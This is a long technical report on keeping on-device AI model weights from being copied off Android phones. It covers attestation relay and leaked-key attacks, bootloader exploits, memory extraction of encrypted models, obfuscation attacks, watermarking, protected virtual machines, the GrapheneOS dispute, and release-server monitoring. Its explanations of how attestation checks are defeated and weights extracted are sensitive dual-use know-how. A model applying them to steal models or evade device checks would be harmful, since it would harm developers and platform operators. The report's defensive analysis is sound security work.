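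Le Guevel notes that an Android attestation has no field for the connection, the session or the device that presents it, so a relayed certificate chain looks just like a local one to the server. Other attestation systems have the same gap. Zhou and colleagues got past SafetyNet with results from a second device, and Apple warns of compromised phones that act as brokers.

An attestation can also be wrong about the phone that made it. The secure hardware signs the boot state it receives during startup, and an attacker who has taken over the startup code can supply a false state.

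### The cuckoo attack

*Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (Parno, 2008) described the relay problem for PCs. Many PCs contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that can sign a description of the software the computer has started. The manufacturer certifies the chip's key, but the certificate shows only that the key belongs to some TPM, not which computer contains it.

Suppose Alice wants to check her PC for malware before she types a password. Malware on the PC can forward her challenge to the attacker's own computer, whose genuine TPM signs a correct statement that the computer is running approved software. Alice accepts the statement and types her password into the infected PC, where the malware records it. Parno called this a cuckoo attack, after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests, because the attacker substitutes their own TPM for Alice's.

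In Parno's scenario, Alice owns the PC and wants to know its true state. With a model gate, the phone's owner may be the attacker, which rules out the remedies Parno preferred. One was a special port that connects a checking device directly to the TPM, and another was a code on the computer's case that identifies its TPM. Both help someone standing in front of the machine, but a release server only has what the phone's owner chooses to send it.

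Parno also considered timing the reply, since a message that travels further takes longer. But TPMs took half a second or more to identify themselves, and the time varied a lot. A signal at the speed of light could circle the earth about four times while a TPM computed one signature. Phones can also take a second or more to make a key, so a server is unlikely to detect a relay to a nearby phone, which adds only a few hundredths of a second.

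### What a formal analysis found

In *Symbolic Modelling of Remote Attestation Protocols for Device and App Integrity* (2023), Aldoseri, Chothia and colleagues looked for such gaps in Android attestation using a program called the Tamarin Prover. They described the system and its attacker as a set of rules. Tamarin then tried to prove that a security property always holds, or to find a sequence of steps that breaks it. The attacker could control the network, unlock phones and install any app, but couldn't break the cryptography or the secure hardware, or root a phone while it was running.

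Researchers found a relay attack on version 2 of Samsung's Knox attestation. A Knox V2 report described the phone but not the app that had requested it, so the server couldn't tell if the request came from the wrong app. An attacker could install their own app on an unmodified phone, use it to get a good report, and present that report from a rooted phone.

Aldoseri and colleagues reported the attack to Samsung in August 2020. Samsung agreed that it worked in theory, said that version 3 had fixed it, and asked for a working demonstration. The researchers couldn't build one, because Samsung provides the Knox development kit only under a non-disclosure agreement. The attack is therefore a finding about the design that nobody has publicly confirmed on a phone. Samsung later told the researchers that only version 3 would work with Android 13. Analysis with Tamarin found no attack on version 3,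 which includes the app's identity in the report.

The researchers found a different mistake in Google's advice on Android key attestation. The recommended example left out the server's challenge. Each attestation was still unique, because it described a new key, but the server couldn't tell when the phone had made the attestation. The dates in the certificate didn't help, because they came from Android's clock, which an attacker can set. An attacker could set the clock ahead on a healthy phone, attest a key, and present the attestation much later, when the phone was no longer healthy. When the researchers added a challenge to their model, the problem disappeared. Google accepted the report in November 2021 and said it would correct its documentation.

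Aldoseri and colleagues also tested a design very close to the strong exchange for releasing a model key. The server checks the attestation, including the challenge and the app's identity, then encrypts secret program code to the attested key. In a variant, it encrypts a key that unlocks code already in the app. They proved with Tamarin that the attacker in their model never learns the secret, even if the app and server don't use TLS. On a Samsung Galaxy A73, the exchange averaged 2.74 seconds over 100 runs.

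This is good evidence that the strong exchange resists relays if the assumptions hold. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who can root a running phone defeats the exchange. Two of the three methods that security companies described in 2026 also break an assumption, one by using a stolen attestation key and the other by taking over the phone's startup.

### A clean phone answers for a rooted one

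Le Guevel's relay, published in August, used a rooted phone and an unmodified one. The app under attack ran on the rooted phone. When it asked Android for an attestation, Le Guevel's tool intercepted the request and sent the challenge to the unmodified phone, where a small helper app made an attested key in the normal way and returned the certificate chain. The server had refused the rooted phone because its bootloader was unlocked, but it accepted the relayed chain, which reported a locked bootloader and a boot state of Verified.

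Every certificate in the chain was genuine and every statement about the clean phone was true. Google would have had nothing to revoke.

However, the demonstration server didn't check which app had requested the key. The attestation includes that app's name, which here was the helper app's. When Le Guevel added the check in a separate test, the server rejected the relayed chain. Android supplies the app's name, and an attacker can often control Android, but this attestation came from a phone with a good boot state, so its copy of Android gave the correct name. The attacker could give the helper app the genuine app's package name but couldn't sign it with the developer's key.

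An attacker could instead try to make the genuine app on the clean phone request an attestation for another device's challenge and hand over the result. Le Guevel argues that this is impractical, because interfering with a running app usually requires root access, and unlocking the bootloader to get it would show up in the attestation. The argument is reasonable, but Le Guevel didn't test it. It also assumes that the app has no feature that does this for the attacker, such as a forgotten test mode that attests any challenge it receives. Developers should make sure that the released version has no such feature.

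### A host phone with a hidden attestation key

In January, Guardsquare reported a method called Remote Key Attestation, in which a host phone produces attestations for other phones, its clients. In one version, the host has an unlocked bootloader and a leaked attestation key. The client sends the host the server's challenge and the details of the requesting app. A program with full control of the host puts those details into the attestation and signs it with the leaked key. The server receives a validly signed but false description of a locked phone running the genuine app.

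Someone with a leaked key can forge attestations without a second phone. Once a keybox is public, Google can find it and revoke its certificates. According to Guardsquare, developers in the rooting community moved the key to a host to hide it. Many people can then use the key without having a copy.

Even when the private key is hidden, every client and server receives its certificate chain, including the serial number Google needs to revoke the certificate. But Google must first detect that someone is abusing the certificate, which is harder when it can't find the keybox online. The method probably keeps leaked keys usable for longer, but Guardsquare doesn't say by how much.

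### A phone that falsely reports a locked bootloader

The other version of Guardsquare's method uses a host phone with a flaw in its startup code instead of a leaked key. An attacker can exploit the flaw to change the bootloader so that it reports to both Android and the secure hardware that it is locked, while it starts a modified operating system. The secure hardware then signs the false boot state with its genuine attestation key. Guardsquare names one published tool that does this on some phones with MediaTek chips.

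The host can then answer attestation requests on behalf of phones that don't have the flaw. This helps people who want to keep using their own rooted phones, but a model thief doesn't need the relay, because the thief can buy one phone with the flaw, run the genuine app on it and copy the model after the app decrypts it.

A careless manufacturer can create a similar problem without any flaw in the code. The security company NCC Group explains that chip makers give phone manufacturers sample software to get new phones running quickly, and that this software is initially signed with test keys included in every standard copy of Android. If a manufacturer forgets to replace those keys before selling the phone, anyone can sign a modified version of Android and the phone will accept it, even with the bootloader locked. A server should be able to catch this by refusing any attestation in which verifiedBootKey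 is the hash of a known test key. That check won't catch an exploited bootloader, which can presumably supply the hash of the manufacturer's real key.

If an attacker instead waits until the phone has started and then roots it through a flaw in Android, the reported boot state is still accurate, and the server has to rely mainly on checking the phone's patch level.

### Three defences against each attack

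The table shows how each method fares against three defences recommended earlier. "Tested" means someone tried it on real phones, "reported" means Guardsquare describes it, and "inferred" means it follows from how the systems work.

| Attack | Check the app's identity | Encrypt the model key to the attested key | Require RKP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean phone with the attacker's helper app | Stops it (tested) | Not enough alone, because the helper app can decrypt the reply (inferred) | No effect, because the clean phone may use RKP (inferred) |
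| Host phone with a hidden leaked key | Fails, because the host inserts the genuine app's details (reported) | Fails, because the host can make a key pair whose private half it knows (inferred) | Stops it if the leaked key came from a factory (reported) |
| Host phone with an exploited boot chain | Fails, because the attacker controls the software that names the app (inferred) | Fails, because the attacker can tell the secure hardware to decrypt the reply (inferred) | Fails, because the exploit works on some RKP phones (reported) |

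Only one of the nine results comes from a published test, so the table is a guide to what a developer should expect and what is worth testing.

Encrypting the reply doesn't by itself stop an attacker who uses a clean phone. The private key never leaves that phone, but the app that created the key can use it. If the server doesn't check the app's identity, the attacker's helper app can ask the phone to decrypt the reply and then send the model key to the attacker.

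The two checks work much better together. If the server accepts only keys that belong to the genuine app, the helper app has no key of its own that the server will encrypt to, and an uncompromised copy of Android prevents it from using the genuine app's key. Encryption then protects against the case that worried Le Guevel, in which the attacker somehow gets the genuine app to attest a relayed challenge. Only the genuine app on the clean phone can decrypt the server's reply, so the reply is useless to the attacker's device. The proof by Aldoseri and colleagues covers this combination.

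Neither check is reliable once the attacker controls the host's operating system. Encryption might still stop some existing relay services, if their hosts can return only attestations and not decrypted keys. Their operators could add the ability to return keys fairly easily, so a developer shouldn't count on encryption to stop them.

Requiring RKP blocks leaked factory keys, so the hardest remaining case is a phone with an exploited boot chain. Google could stop issuing certificates to the affected phones. A developer who doesn't want to wait can request the phone's brand and model in the attestation and refuse phone models with a known flaw. Changing the bootloader shouldn't be enough to falsify those names, because the secure hardware checks them. But this also blocks people who own the same phone and haven't tampered with it, and it only works for flaws the developer knows about.

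Every Android key gate should check the app's identity and encrypt the model key, because both take very little effort and exclude no honest owners whose phones already pass the other checks. Whether to also require RKP depends on how many customers have older phones.

### Passing once and proving it again

Le Guevel's relay succeeded partly because the server requested evidence only once. A server could require the app to sign a new value with the attested key later in the session. The rooted phone doesn't have that key, so the attacker would have to keep the clean phone online and forward each value to it. Le Guevel suggests this defence without having built it, and says it would slow the relay down but not stop it.

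Requiring repeated signatures adds work mostly for someone who runs a relay for many people. Suppose a host phone can sign five requests a second. If the server requires one signature per client, the host can get 432,000 clients past the gate in a day. If the server requires a new signature from each client every minute, the host can support only 300 clients at a time.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can require a signature with every request, so a client that depends on a relay loses access when the relay stops answering. But an app that runs its model offline usually receives the model key in a single exchange, so a thief needs the relay to work for only a few seconds.

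Leases help somewhat against people who depend on a relay. These people must find a working relay for every renewal, and some will give up.

### Why the server can't ask which phone it is

If every attestation contained a permanent identifier for the phone, a server could detect that one phone was producing attestations for hundreds of others. It could also give each phone only one copy of the model key. This would make it much harder to share one phone as a host for many others, but it wouldn't stop a thief from using a different phone once.

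It also wouldn't show which phone is connecting, because a rooted phone could claim to be the clean phone whose identifier appears in the attestation. The server can detect the swap only if it knows from another source which phone the customer should have.

Android restricts permanent identifiers because they would also let companies track people. ID attestation, which Google added in Android 8.0, lets secure hardware confirm details that identify a phone, but ordinary apps can't use it to get a serial number. They can't use the attestation's uniqueId field either.

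Parno noticed the same conflict in 2008. TPMs had recently gained a feature called Direct Anonymous Attestation, which proves that a genuine TPM signed a message without revealing which one. This protects the owner's privacy, but it also prevents anyone checking the signature from detecting that it came from the wrong TPM.

Newer designs are meant to detect relays without a permanent identifier. In *PRA-TLS* (2026), two programs in the secure area of one machine can derive the same secret key, which differs on every other machine. One program encrypts the server's challenge with this key before it goes into the evidence, and the other decrypts it. If an attacker has sent the request to another machine, the keys differ and decryption fails. A phone version would need a program in the secure hardware that the app could trust, and most phone makers don't let outside developers install one.

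*TEE Anchor* (2026) instead proves that a machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation. This suits a data centre, where an attacker can't easily reach the hardware, but not a model on the public's phones, because a thief can buy a phone. It could also suit a company that provides phones only to its own employees. The company knows which phones it bought, and Android lets it request stronger identifiers on phones it manages, so its server can refuse an attestation from any phone that isn't on its list.

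## Protecting the model after the key is released

Even if an unmodified phone runs the genuine app, makes its own attested key and receives the model key after a truthful attestation, its owner may still be able to copy the model later. The attestation describes how the phone started, not what is running on it afterwards.

### An attestation is a snapshot

Rooting a running phone through a flaw in Android doesn't change the boot state recorded at startup. A new attestation, with a new challenge and key, will still show a locked bootloader and a boot state of Verified.

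The attacker can then copy the decrypted weights from memory while the model runs. *FlexServe* (2026), a paper on running language models more safely on phones, also points out this risk.

A thief can also choose when to attack. They can get the model on a healthy phone, switch the phone off so that it doesn't install updates, and wait for someone to publish a flaw in its version of Android. They can then turn it on without a network connection, use the flaw to take control of Android, and have the secure hardware decrypt the model key. If the key was on a lease that has since expired, the genuine app would delete it the next time it ran, but the thief can take control before opening the app. The release server receives one ordinary request and nothing suspicious afterwards.

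### Copying encrypted models from memory

Several studies have measured how easily an attacker can extract models from apps, although none describes a model behind an attestation gate. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. Of the 1,468 apps that had AI models on the phone, 602 (41%) left them unencrypted. On Google Play, only 26% of the apps that contained models encrypted them.

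The researchers then used their own phones to run some of the apps with encrypted models, and searched the phones' memory for decrypted copies. They managed to trigger the AI feature in 29 apps and obtained models from 18 of them. The paper reports this as 66%, but 18 out of 29 is 62%. One lending app had encrypted its models individually, packed them into an archive and encrypted that too. The extra layer didn't help, because the app had to remove both layers before using the models.

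This is clear evidence that people can copy encrypted models from phones, but it is old and the largest model was only 20 MB. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) later tried the same tool on ten encrypted models in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* and didn't recover any complete, usable models. The tool couldn't interfere with some apps, and it had trouble finding where a model began and ended in memory. Other apps wouldn't run their AI features without a local bank account or phone number.

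A thief who is a real customer already has the account and the phone number. When calculating their 62% figure, Sun and colleagues excluded apps whose AI feature they couldn't trigger. Nayan and colleagues counted such apps as failures, so the two results are probably closer than they look.

### Using a model without copying it

An attacker may be able to use an encrypted model without obtaining its weights. In *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, Pastuszak (2026) investigated Apple's encryption for models in its Core ML format. Apple's development software encrypts the model and uploads the key to Apple, and the app downloads the key when it first runs. FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, handles the download and decryption in code that Apple has made very hard to read.

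Pastuszak couldn't get the key, but attached a debugger to the running app and sent the model their own inputs. This gives an attacker free use of the model on that phone, which may be all a casual copier wants, but a competitor who wants to modify the model or ship it in another product needs the weights.

*Breaking SafetyCore* reports that researchers copied an unencrypted model from a Pixel 6 running Android 15. SafetyCore uses the model to detect nudity in images. The researchers found an ordinary model file among the service's downloads and recognised it by the letters "TFL3" near the beginning. They used the weights to work out how to alter images so that the model would misjudge them. The case shows what someone can do with a stolen model, but not how hard it is to defeat encryption.

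### Repeat attestation and recent patches

Leases and fresh attestations don't by themselves detect a phone that someone rooted after startup. They are more useful if the server also raises the minimum patch level, because the thief then has to break into a recently updated phone each time.

Suppose Google fixes a flaw in the October 2026 update, and someone publishes a working attack in November. A server that accepts updates up to three months old will still accept phones with the August and September updates, and won't exclude every vulnerable phone until January. A server that raises its minimum to October as soon as the attack appears excludes them two months earlier, but it also refuses honest owners whose phone manufacturers haven't released the October update.

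The developer can soften this by applying the higher minimum only to new versions of the model, so these owners keep the version they have. Neither policy helps against a flaw that Google hasn't fixed, or against a thief who already has the model key and keeps the phone switched off.

### Making the copy harder to find or use

Apps can also keep the weights in memory for less time. In 12 of the 15 apps for which Sun and colleagues list results, their tool captured the model just before the app released the memory holding it. Wiping the weights first would have defeated that method. Wiping adds very little overhead, although unloading the model whenever it is idle makes the user wait for it to load again. The tool could also capture models as they loaded, so wiping is only a partial defence.

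Obfuscation disguises a model's structure and weights so that a copy is harder to use. Huang and colleagues report that with one such tool, DynaMO, an attack recovered 52.52% of the weights instead of 98.76%, but memory use rose by 28.1%. That is a considerable increase on a phone that already has to hold a 2 GB model. An obfuscated model must still give the right answers, so an attacker who watches it run can gradually work out what the obfuscation does.

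### Marking copies

A developer who can't prevent a leak may want to prove that a suspected copy came from their model. *THEMIS* describes a tool that adds a watermark by changing selected weights so that the model gives a particular answer to secret test inputs, such as pictures with a small square in one corner. The owner can then test a rival's app without seeing its model's weights. The tool successfully marked the models in 327 of 403 apps from Google Play.

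Huang and colleagues report that the watermark can reduce the model's accuracy by up to 12.76% when the tool lacks the list of labels the model uses. They also warn that a thief can disrupt the watermark by converting the model to another format or having the app alter its inputs and outputs.

Such a watermark could help in a dispute like the one between Douyin and Yiruike, but it is the same in every copy, so it can't show which phone a leak came from. Tracing a leak requires a different mark for each phone. The mark can be small, because 23 bits are enough to number more than 8 million phones. Giving each phone its own mark is harder if all the phones download the same encrypted file.

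One solution would be to leave a small set of weights out of the shared file and have the release server send each phone its own marked version of those weights along with the model key. At 1 MB per phone, they would total 5 terabytes for 5 million phones, compared with 10 petabytes for separately encrypted models. But a thief with two phones could compare the copies, find the weights that differ and change them.

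Even an intact mark identifies only a phone or an account. The thief may have paid cash for the phone and opened the account under a false name, or malware may have copied the model from an innocent customer's phone. Tracing is probably most useful when the developer supplies a model to a limited number of business customers under contract.

### Keeping part of the model on a server

A phone's owner can't extract model weights that are never sent to the phone. Apple keeps its larger models on servers. According to The Next Web's *Apple's real AI story isn't Siri*, two of the five models in Apple's third generation run on the device and the other three run in the cloud, including the one for the most complex reasoning. Apple has to pay for those servers, and users need a connection and have to send their requests off the phone.

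A developer could instead split one model, keeping most of its layers on the phone and the rest on a server. This is slow for a language model, which produces text a piece at a time and needs each piece to calculate the next. If every piece requires a 50-millisecond trip to the server, an answer of 200 pieces takes an extra ten seconds. The app also stops working offline. A thief who has copied the layers from the phone might still be able to train a replacement for the missing ones, using the app's answers as examples.

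### Splitting a model inside the phone

Other designs keep a small part of the work in the TEE and send the heavy calculations to the graphics processor, which is much faster but can be observed by the attacker. Let W be a matrix of secret weights and X the data the model is processing. The TEE disguises W as W′, and the graphics processor calculates XW′. The TEE then removes the effect of the disguise to get XW, the result the model needs.

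A completely random disguise would hide the weights well. The TEE could add a random table R, so that the graphics processor returns

X(W + R) = XW + XR

But the TEE would then have to calculate XR, which takes as much work as calculating XW, and subtract it. Practical systems therefore disguise W in ways that take less computation, such as shuffling its columns, multiplying each column by a secret number, or adding a mask with a simple structure.

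*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that these disguises reveal too much. For example, multiplying the column (3, 4) by 2 gives (6, 8), which is longer but points in the same direction. Many developers make their models by adjusting a public one, and the columns of the two models still point in similar directions, so the paper's attack, Collapse, can use the public model to match up the shuffled columns. It removes the masks by comparing several disguised versions of the same weights, then corrects the remaining errors with a little training. The attacker needs less than 1% as much data as the developer used to adjust the model.

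Collapse produced close copies of models protected by several published methods, including ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO. The tests covered models with up to 1.5 billion weights. The researchers designed a stronger disguise that made the copies only about as accurate as what an attacker could achieve without seeing any weights. They tested it only against the existing version of Collapse, so an attack designed for the new disguise might do better.

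Running the whole model in the TEE makes a disguise unnecessary, and recent research has made this much faster. *TZ-LLM* (2025) describes a system that gives the TEE access to the phone's AI processor. According to Huang and colleagues, users wait 5.2% to 28.3% longer for the first piece of an answer than without protection, and the rest arrives 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. Many users would accept these delays, but app developers still face the access problem that held back Offline Model Guard.

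### Shipping a model the developer can afford to lose

The most reliable way to limit the damage is to keep the most valuable model off phones. Failing that, the developer can ship a model that has a good free substitute, as Google does with Gemini Nano, for which the open Gemma 4 is a substitute. *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, July 2026) describes a version of Gemma 4 that Google adapted for the AI processor in its Pixel phones, which makes the open model a closer substitute on those phones.

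A company without an open model to build on can estimate whether it can bear the loss. Suppose that running a model on phones saves $4 million a year in server costs, the chance of at least one theft that year is 63%, and a leak would cost $5 million. The expected loss is 0.63 × $5 million = $3.15 million, which is less than the savings, so putting the model on phones is narrowly worthwhile. If a leak would cost $10 million, the expected loss is $6.3 million, and the company should ship a less valuable model, which gives users poorer answers when they are offline.

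### Running the model in a protected virtual machine

Some Android phones can run part of an app in a protected virtual machine (pVM), a software computer with its own small operating system. A program called a hypervisor runs beneath Android and controls which memory Android and the pVM can each use. Google requires the hypervisor to keep Android out of the pVM's memory even if an attacker has taken over Android, and to wipe that memory before Android reuses it.

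An app could put the model and the code that runs it inside the pVM. The rest of the app would send the user's requests to the pVM and receive the answers, and the decrypted weights would stay inside. Someone who rooted Android after startup could then use the model but couldn't read its weights from memory.

Android starts the pVM, so an attacker who controls Android could try to load different code into it. Google's *Protected Virtual Machine Firmware* explains that the pVM therefore can't trust the settings it receives from Android. A small trusted program runs first and checks what the pVM is about to load.

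The release server also needs evidence that the right code is running, which Google's *VM Remote Attestation* describes how to obtain. A model gate could use it like this:

1. The app starts a pVM with the developer's model-running code, and the release server sends a challenge.
2. The code in the pVM requests an attestation that contains the challenge.
3. A separate virtual machine, which Google's RKP server has already checked, examines the record of what the pVM loaded.
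4. The pVM receives a certificate chain and a private key that nothing outside it knows.
5. The code in the pVM makes an encryption key pair and signs the public half with that private key.
6. The release server checks the certificates, the signature and the fields below, then encrypts the model key to the pVM's public key.

| Field | Contents | What the release server does |
|---|---|---|
| attestationChallenge | The server's challenge | Compares it with the one it sent |
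| isVmSecure | True only if every stage of the pVM's startup was in normal mode | Requires true |
| vmComponents | The name, security version and code hash of each app package and system module in the pVM, with a hash for the authority behind it | Accepts only approved code |

With ordinary key attestation, the server relies on Android for the name of the app. With pVM attestation, it gets a hash of the code that will receive the model key, and this evidence remains valid even if Android is compromised. Relaying the attestation doesn't help a thief much, because only the approved code in the pVM that produced it can decrypt the server's reply.

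The developer still has to write the pVM's code carefully, because if a bug lets the app request the weights, the hypervisor won't stop the pVM from sending them. The server should also reject old versions with known flaws, since an attacker can install one and request a new attestation. A flaw in the hypervisor would expose the weights directly. Anyone who can use the model can still collect its answers and try to train an imitation.

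Speed may be another problem. More than half of the apps with models in Sun and colleagues' study used the graphics processor, so a pVM needs access to similar hardware without exposing the weights to Android. Huang and colleagues describe ASGARD, a research system that does this for AI processors.

### Which phones support it

Google's page on pVM attestation gives machine-learning models as an example of what the feature could protect, but many phones, even recent ones, may not support it. Google has "strongly recommended" the feature since Android 15 but doesn't require it, and manufacturers can switch it off. It works only with Microdroid, Google's small version of Android for virtual machines. Google's *Android Virtualization Framework (AVF) overview* also describes the programming interface for starting virtual machines as optional.

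Phones also use different hypervisors, such as Google's pKVM and Qualcomm's Gunyah. *A Linux VM on Android via AVF* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2025) shows that Android's Linux Terminal app uses an unprotected virtual machine, so a phone that can run the app doesn't necessarily support pVMs.

pVM support should become more consistent. Google announced in *Android's pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software* (2025) that pKVM had reached Level 5 of SESIP, a security certification scheme. Google plans to require manufacturers to use isolation that meets the same standard for various security tasks, but that doesn't guarantee every app will be able to run a model in a pVM.

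In October, *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) introduced AISeal, Google's system for running sensitive AI tasks in a pVM. Its stated purpose is to protect personal data, such as emails and calendar entries, if an attacker takes over Android. The same isolation could protect a model's weights if Google encrypts them in storage and releases the key only to the pVM. Google hasn't announced that AISeal does this, and no AI model on a phone is publicly known to have its key protected this way.

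## Refusals, monitoring and fallbacks

A release server also refuses honest users. The developer needs to know roughly how many are refused and why. Some can get the model by updating an app or waiting a day, while others will never pass.

### Honest owners who fail

A rule that requires recent security updates probably refuses the most people, since Google estimated that it would reduce strong verdicts by 14.5%. Google expected its other 2025 changes to reduce LICENSED verdicts by about 2.5% and responses with optional signals by 7%. These averages include some phones that a developer would want to refuse, so the share of honest owners affected is somewhat lower.

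Some unmodified phones fail attestation. PiunikaWeb (2026) collected complaints from Pixel 4 series owners whose locked phones still ran Google's own software but had lost their certification. One owner reported that a Google support agent said 17,000 phones were affected, including some from the Pixel 5 series, and that there was no fix. A support agent may not be a reliable source for either claim. These phones no longer get security updates, which would explain a missing strong label but not the loss of certification.

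Owners can also suddenly lose access if Google revokes an attestation key that their phones share. During a 20-day security incident in October 2024, some devices failed Play Integrity checks while Google's security team and a phone maker worked on a fix (Google, 2024). Google didn't say whether the incident involved a revoked key. The outage tracker StatusGator recorded an earlier version of Google's notice that named the phone maker as Vivo.

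Outages affect everyone who needs a verdict at the time. Google's status dashboard lists 16 Play Integrity incidents between August 2023 and September 2026, including the one in October 2024. Ten lasted less than a day. In May 2024, some developers' requests to decrypt tokens failed during an incident of just over two days, so their servers couldn't read verdicts even from healthy phones. Google (2026) described the main effect of a 15-day incident in 2026 as a delay for apps that were turning on Play Integrity for the first time.

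The fault may also be in the developer's server, for example if it lacks Google's new root certificate, as Bayton warned. In July 2026, Google's payment app refused some Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones that passed Play Integrity. Android Authority's *Google Wallet broken on your Pixel?* (2026) reports that some owners reset their phones without success before Google fixed the problem on its servers. An app that can't get a model should tell its users when the problem isn't on their phone, so that they don't erase the phone unnecessarily.

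### The dispute over GrapheneOS

GrapheneOS is a version of Android designed for privacy and security. After installing it on a Pixel, the owner relocks the bootloader, and Verified Boot checks the system against the GrapheneOS project's key. A server can confirm this through key attestation, but the phone can't get Play Integrity's device label, because Google hasn't certified the system.

GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* argues that direct key attestation gives developers better evidence and lets them choose which systems to trust. It says apps refuse GrapheneOS only because the project doesn't license Google's apps, not for security reasons. The project has a point about security, because the device label ignores the patch level, as Android Enterprise Community's *Google Play Integrity API behavioral changes* notes. A gate that requires only this label can therefore accept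 a phone that hasn't been updated in three years and refuse a fully updated GrapheneOS phone.

Google says it can't vouch for software it hasn't tested. Certified phones have passed hundreds of compatibility tests and follow Android's security and permissions rules. Android Authority's *Sorry, custom ROM fans* (2024) quotes Shawn Willden, who works on Android's secure hardware: "If it's not an official OS, we have to assume it's bad." He added that people at Google were open to certifying alternative systems, but that too few people used them to justify the work.

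That is a sensible default for a service that has to judge every version of Android automatically. It is a less convincing reason for an individual developer to refuse GrapheneOS, since the developer can recognise the project's keys and examine its public code.

The dispute became more hostile in November 2026. *GrapheneOS claims Google is now waging war against it* (Simons, 2026) reports the project's claim that Google was using its app licence terms to threaten phone makers who worked with GrapheneOS. The project called Play Integrity illegal and Google's behaviour anti-competitive, and said it wanted to talk to the US attorney general. Google had not responded to these allegations when the article appeared. *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives* (Rudra, 2026) reports that GrapheneOS doesn't try to fake certification, because any method would be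 fragile and need constant repair.

Other apps have refused these owners too. Holwerda (2026), in *Volkswagen blocks custom Android ROM users from VW application*, quotes a report that drivers with GrapheneOS and similar systems could no longer check their car's range or control its charging from their phones. Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) lists the Android app for the EU's Digital Identity Wallet as another example. Unified Attestation, a European alternative to Play Integrity, is also disputed. PiunikaWeb's *GrapheneOS calls on privacy focused app developers to boycott European Unified Attestation* (2026) explains that GrapheneOS objects to phone companies deciding which systems may run apps.

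### Accepting chosen boot keys

A developer who checks key attestations directly doesn't have to wait for Google. The server can accept SelfSigned if the bootloader is locked and verifiedBootKey is on a list of approved keys. It should still check everything else, including the patch level and the app's identity.

GrapheneOS publishes a signed list of keys for 21 Pixel models, including only devices that still receive proper security updates. The server should check the list's signature and timestamp so an attacker can't substitute an old version. Somebody also has to review and add keys when GrapheneOS supports new phones.

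Accepting these keys should add little risk of theft, because the owner of a locked GrapheneOS phone can't simply turn on root access. If the owner builds a modified version, it will have a different key.

The exception creates a problem for a gate that also requires Play Integrity. The server has to waive the device label for GrapheneOS phones, so someone with a leaked attestation key could forge an attestation with an approved boot key and avoid Google's check. Requiring the new ECDSA root for these phones would stop forgers who have only a factory key. It would also exclude any supported Pixel that still uses a factory key, so the developer should test each model first.

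Approved boot keys won't help most alternative operating systems other than GrapheneOS. The *About* page of attestation.app, GrapheneOS's own verification service, says that most of them lack full Verified Boot and that most phones don't support it with a custom key. Users of these systems usually have to leave the bootloader unlocked, which is a good reason for a model gate to refuse the phone.

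### What regulators have done

No regulator appears to have ordered Google to change Play Integrity in 2025 or 2026. The closest action concerned a different part of Android. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission (2026) ordered Google to give rival AI services equal access to Android features under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law on large technology platforms. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* gives the number of features as 11. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the gate* reports that Google has until 2027 to comply, and criticises the Commission for allowing discretionary control after ruling it out in an earlier decision on Apple.

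That order covers which AI services can use Android's features, while GrapheneOS's complaint is about which operating systems can run apps. One person raised the complaint with the Commission and posted the reply in *I complained to the European Comission Digital Markets Act Team*. The DMA team promised to take the information into account, which does not amount to opening an investigation.

### What to log

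Google advises developers to collect Play Integrity verdicts for a while before enforcing any rules. For a model gate, the developer can run the checks in the existing app for a few weeks and count how many phones would fail. This has to happen before the model is available, because a server that doesn't enforce its rules gives the model to everyone.

Once releases begin, the server should record the following for each request:

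- the time, the model version, the decision and the rule behind any refusal
- the certificate chain, including its serial numbers and root
- the boot state, patch level and security levels
- the phone's brand and model, as the app reports them and in the attestation if available
- the app's version and a coded account number

The full chain is worth keeping for a limited time. If the developer finds a mistake in the checking code, they can run the corrected code on the stored chains to find phones that should have failed.

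### Patterns that suggest abuse

Guardsquare recommends looking for the first three patterns in this table. The last two are more likely to expose a fault in the server.

| Pattern | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| One factory key appears on several manufacturers' phones | A leaked attestation key | Hold requests that use the key |
| One RKP key appears on clearly different phones | One phone is answering for others | Hold requests that use the key |
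| Requests from one key suddenly rise | A shared keybox or a relay | Compare with other keys, then hold |
| Refusals for one reason suddenly rise | An outage or a server error | Check the server and Google's dashboard |
| Refusals almost stop | A check is no longer running | Suspend all releases and test the server |

A careful forger can avoid the first pattern by making the app report the brand the leaked key belongs to. A thief who makes a single request won't show up in any of the first three patterns, as with Apple's fraud metric.

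The developer has to set the volume threshold high enough to avoid frequent false alarms but low enough to catch a leaked key. Suppose 2,000 factory keys each appear in about 20 requests a week. If requests arrive independently, an alert at 34 will go off by chance about five times a week. An alert at 45 will almost never do so, but would still catch the 400 requests in the earlier example of a leaked key. Real traffic is less even, and every key gets busier when a new model comes out, so it helps to compare each key's share of all requests.

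### Who reviews alerts and when to suspend releases

Guardsquare recommends automatic responses because people who run a relay can quickly switch to another phone or key. The server can hold suspicious requests immediately, and an engineer can review them within a day. A mistaken hold delays an honest owner by a day, but the developer can't undo a mistaken release. The support team should see the same alerts, since a hundred complaints about one phone model may point to a fault before the engineers notice it.

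Suspending every release is a bigger decision, so the developer should choose in advance who can make it, including at weekends. Suspension is justified if the server accepts a test attestation it should refuse, or if someone shows they can get past the gate on many types of phone. An automated test can send the server an attestation from an unlocked phone every hour and send an alert if the server accepts it.

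If the model key itself appears online, suspending releases of that version affects only honest users. The developer should keep serving them and release the next version sooner.

### The privacy cost of the logs

A log that links a phone's successive RKP certificates to one account undoes the privacy that RKP provides. Guardsquare also suggests fingerprinting, which recognises a phone by a combination of its other characteristics. This may work even after a factory reset, so it can help find abuse but could also be used to track honest owners.

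The log is also sensitive because it shows who uses GrapheneOS or has an old, vulnerable phone, and because a burglar or stalker could use the request times to learn when somebody is awake.

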